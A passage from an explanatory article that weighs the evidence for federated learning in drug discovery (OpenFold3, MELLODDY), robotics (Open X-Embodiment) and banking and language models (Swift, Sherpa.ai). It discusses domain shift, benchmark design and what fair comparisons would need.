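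With 1,056 structures, the margin of error on each percentage is about 3 points, or somewhat more because structures from one project resemble each other, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains. The federated model still misplaced more than half of the ligands. Boltz-2 and its rivals place roughly 75% of ligands correctly on a public benchmark. They are much less accurate on company data, though this may be partly because the companies' cases are harder.

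The improvement came from the private structures, not from newer public data. As a control, the researchers also fine-tuned OpenFold3 on public structures released up to November 2025, and NetEase reports that this version did clearly worse than the federated model. Gabriele Corso, chief executive of the company behind Boltz, told reporters that his team had also seen clear improvements when it fine-tuned models on companies' private data.

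Apheris states that the federated model beat every model fine-tuned on one company's data, but its summary gives no scores for those models, so it is unclear how much a company gained from its partners' structures beyond what its own provided. If the best single-company model placed 45% of ligands correctly, joining added little for that company, while a score of 32% would mean that most of the gain came from the partners. The test set also matters. A single-company model tested on all 1,056 structures would be tested mostly on other companies' projects, but a company deciding whether to join needs to compare the models on its own projects.

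The partners' data could also have helped by adding volume rather than variety. An average company had about 4,000 structures, a fifth of the federation's total. A size-matched comparison would use about 800 structures from each of the five companies.

NetEase attributes the gain, which is larger than MELLODDY's, to better base models, more mature software and improved federated methods. The scarcity of structural data probably matters at least as much. MELLODDY's members had an average of 260 million measurements each, while the 20,000 private structures roughly tripled the drug-related structures available for training. Structures also depend less than assay results on how each laboratory runs the test. A protein and a ligand bind in the same way whichever company owns the crystal, so companies differ mainly in which molecules they cover, and pooling is best at widening that coverage.

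The companies also removed some differences between their datasets before training. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes how they agreed on a common format, shared quality thresholds and a standard way to split the data. During training, they averaged their models after every ten steps, which limited how far each copy could drift towards the best fit for its own company's data.

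The model also improved on a task the companies hadn't tuned it for, which is some evidence of broader learning. It predicted the interface between proteins well in 62.6% of 443 test complexes made of several proteins, compared with about 40% for the public reference model, according to 网易. But these complexes also came from participating companies, so they don't show how the model would do elsewhere.

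Four of the network's nine members didn't take part, and their structures would make a good external test, but outsiders will find it hard to run because only the participating companies receive the model. A second project, AISB Bind, may reveal more about conflicting labels. In that project, AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson are training a model on assay measurements as well as structures to predict how tightly molecules bind.

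### Gaps that every company shares

Federation can't supply data that nobody has collected. BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) reports that the whole industry has too few observations of how the living body absorbs, distributes and eliminates drugs, and of whether drugs work in patients. If ten companies each have such results for 30 comparable compounds, even a perfect federation can train on only 300.

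The companies' data also share gaps. Most come from molecules relevant to known diseases, Amsen explains, and models also need to learn from less-studied molecules and failed experiments. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, told her that the bottleneck is the diversity of the data. If ten companies all avoid the same region of chemistry, a joint model lacks data on it just as each company's own model does. Similarly, pooling hospitals' data can't expose an artefact that all of them share.

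Engkvist suggests that companies might do better to generate new data together and publish them. OpenBind, a British-led project, aims to produce more than 500,000 protein–ligand structures within five years, and it released its first dataset and model in August 2026. Such a project can choose molecules to fill gaps in the data, whereas a federation is limited to what its members have already archived.

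### Robots in different laboratories

In robotics, the sites are laboratories, each with its own robot arms, cameras and tasks. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) pooled more than a million recorded movements from 22 kinds of robot, contributed by 21 institutions. The laboratories could copy these records into one place because the records contain little private information.

The model receives a camera image and an instruction and has to output a movement. The movement labels conflict between laboratories because the collaboration converted them to a common format but didn't align the laboratories' coordinate systems. The same numbers could therefore move two robots in different directions. A model could cope by recognising the laboratory from the image, but that wouldn't help with an unfamiliar robot.

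Robotics laboratories with little data gained most, as small hospitals did. At five of them, a shared model called RT-1-X succeeded about 50% more often on average than the laboratories' own methods. For robots that already had a large dataset, RT-1-X did worse than the same network trained on that dataset alone. A much larger shared model, RT-2-X, avoided this problem, so RT-1-X probably lacked the capacity to learn from all the laboratories' data at once.

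The most informative experiment removed one partner's data from training. The researchers tested a Google robot on tasks that were absent from its own training data but present in Bridge, a dataset recorded on a different robot. A model trained without the other laboratories' robot data succeeded 27.3% of the time, compared with 75.8% for RT-2-X. When RT-2-X was trained without Bridge, its success rate was 42.8%. Much of the gain therefore came from one partner's relevant data.

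Pooling data from other laboratories taught the robot new skills but did not make its existing ones more robust to new objects, backgrounds and surroundings. RT-2-X succeeded in 61% of trials with such changes, and the model without the pooled data succeeded in 62%. Both had started from a network trained on a vast number of web images, which may already have taught them to cope with these changes.

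Later robotics research points to the same two influences as the hospital studies, shortcuts and variety. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes poor generalisation in models trained on Open X-Embodiment partly to limited variety within each laboratory's data and large differences between laboratories. If one laboratory films only drawers and another only cups, a model can choose the action from the background and ignore the instruction. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) varied the numbers of environments, objects and demonstrations separately. Success in new environments depended far more on the variety of environments and objects than on the number of demonstrations, and adding demonstrations soon stopped helping. A single research team collected those data, so one institution can produce much of the useful variety itself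 if it can change the setting at will, though a hospital can't choose its patients in that way.

### Banks and artificial institutions

In banks' best-known experiment in cooperating against fraud, the payments network Swift and 13 banks tested a federated model on artificial transactions. Swift reported in 2025 that the model was twice as good at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Such a trial shows that the software works and that the model can find patterns the trial's designers put into the data, but not how much real banks differ in their customers, their fraudsters or their rules for recording fraud.

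Cooperation can also help banks for a reason unrelated to domain shift. When money moves from bank A to bank B, A has the sender's history and B has the recipient's, so a model with access to both has more information about the payment. This arrangement is called vertical federated learning. The hospital federations were horizontal, meaning that each hospital had the same kind of information about different patients. A gain from combining two banks' information about a transaction therefore doesn't show that a fraud model would transfer better to a new bank.

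*Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026), a benchmark from the software company Sherpa.ai, tests horizontal federation by fine-tuning language models on four public text datasets, two of medical questions and two of financial text with labels such as positive or negative sentiment. The federated models performed nearly as well as models trained on all the data in one place and better than models trained on one institution's share.

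Sherpa.ai simulated the institutions in this benchmark by dividing each dataset with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random shares that add up to 1. In the usual version, researchers draw a separate set of shares for each label. One parameter controls how uneven the shares are, from nearly equal to almost everything at one institution.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative sentences, and the draw gives institution A 80% of the positive ones and 30% of the negative ones. A then has 800 positive and 300 negative sentences, and B has 200 and 700, so 73% of A's sentences are positive and 22% of B's. But the sentences within each class were split at random, so A's positive sentences read, on average, like B's, and so do its negative ones. This is a pure prevalence shift, the kind that Godau and colleagues could correct without new labels. For every sentence,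 the odds that it is positive are about 9.3 times as high at A as at B (800/300 divided by 200/700), so a single adjustment to the predicted probabilities would remove the difference.

Two real banks would differ in ways that no single adjustment can fix. Their customers might write in different styles, which changes P(x|y). Or one bank's analysts might label "profits fell less than expected" as positive and the other's as negative, so that P(y|x) differs in opposite directions for different sentences. Randomly dividing one dataset can't create either difference, no matter how uneven the shares are. The benchmark cites earlier work, FedLLM-Bench, which found that tests of federated language models often relied on overly artificial settings.

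The federated model also had more training data than any single-institution model, so it could outperform them even without domain shift. The benchmark is better evidence on the question it was designed for, which is how much accuracy models lose with federated training and with fine-tuning methods that use fewer resources.

### How strong is the evidence in each field?

The table applies the standards for a fair comparison to the four main projects.

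| Project | Real institutions | Comparison with members' own models | Test at an outside institution | Size-matched comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELLODDY | Yes, 10 companies | Yes | No | No |
| OpenFold3 federation | Yes, 5 companies | Yes, but without published scores | No | No |
| Open X-Embodiment | Yes, 21 institutions | Yes | No, only new settings at a member laboratory | No |
| Sherpa.ai's benchmark | No | Yes, for imaginary institutions | No | No |

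MELLODDY is the strongest evidence that members benefit, because ten real companies each compared the joint model with their own, though the benefit was small. The OpenFold3 result could matter more for drug discovery, but how much any one company gained will be unclear until the single-company scores are public. Open X-Embodiment is the only one of the four that removed a partner's data to test what that data contributed.

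The OpenFold3 federation could run a leave-one-site-out test without moving any structures. The original training run took about a month on 80 high-end processors. The test would need five more runs with four companies each, which would take roughly four times as much computing.
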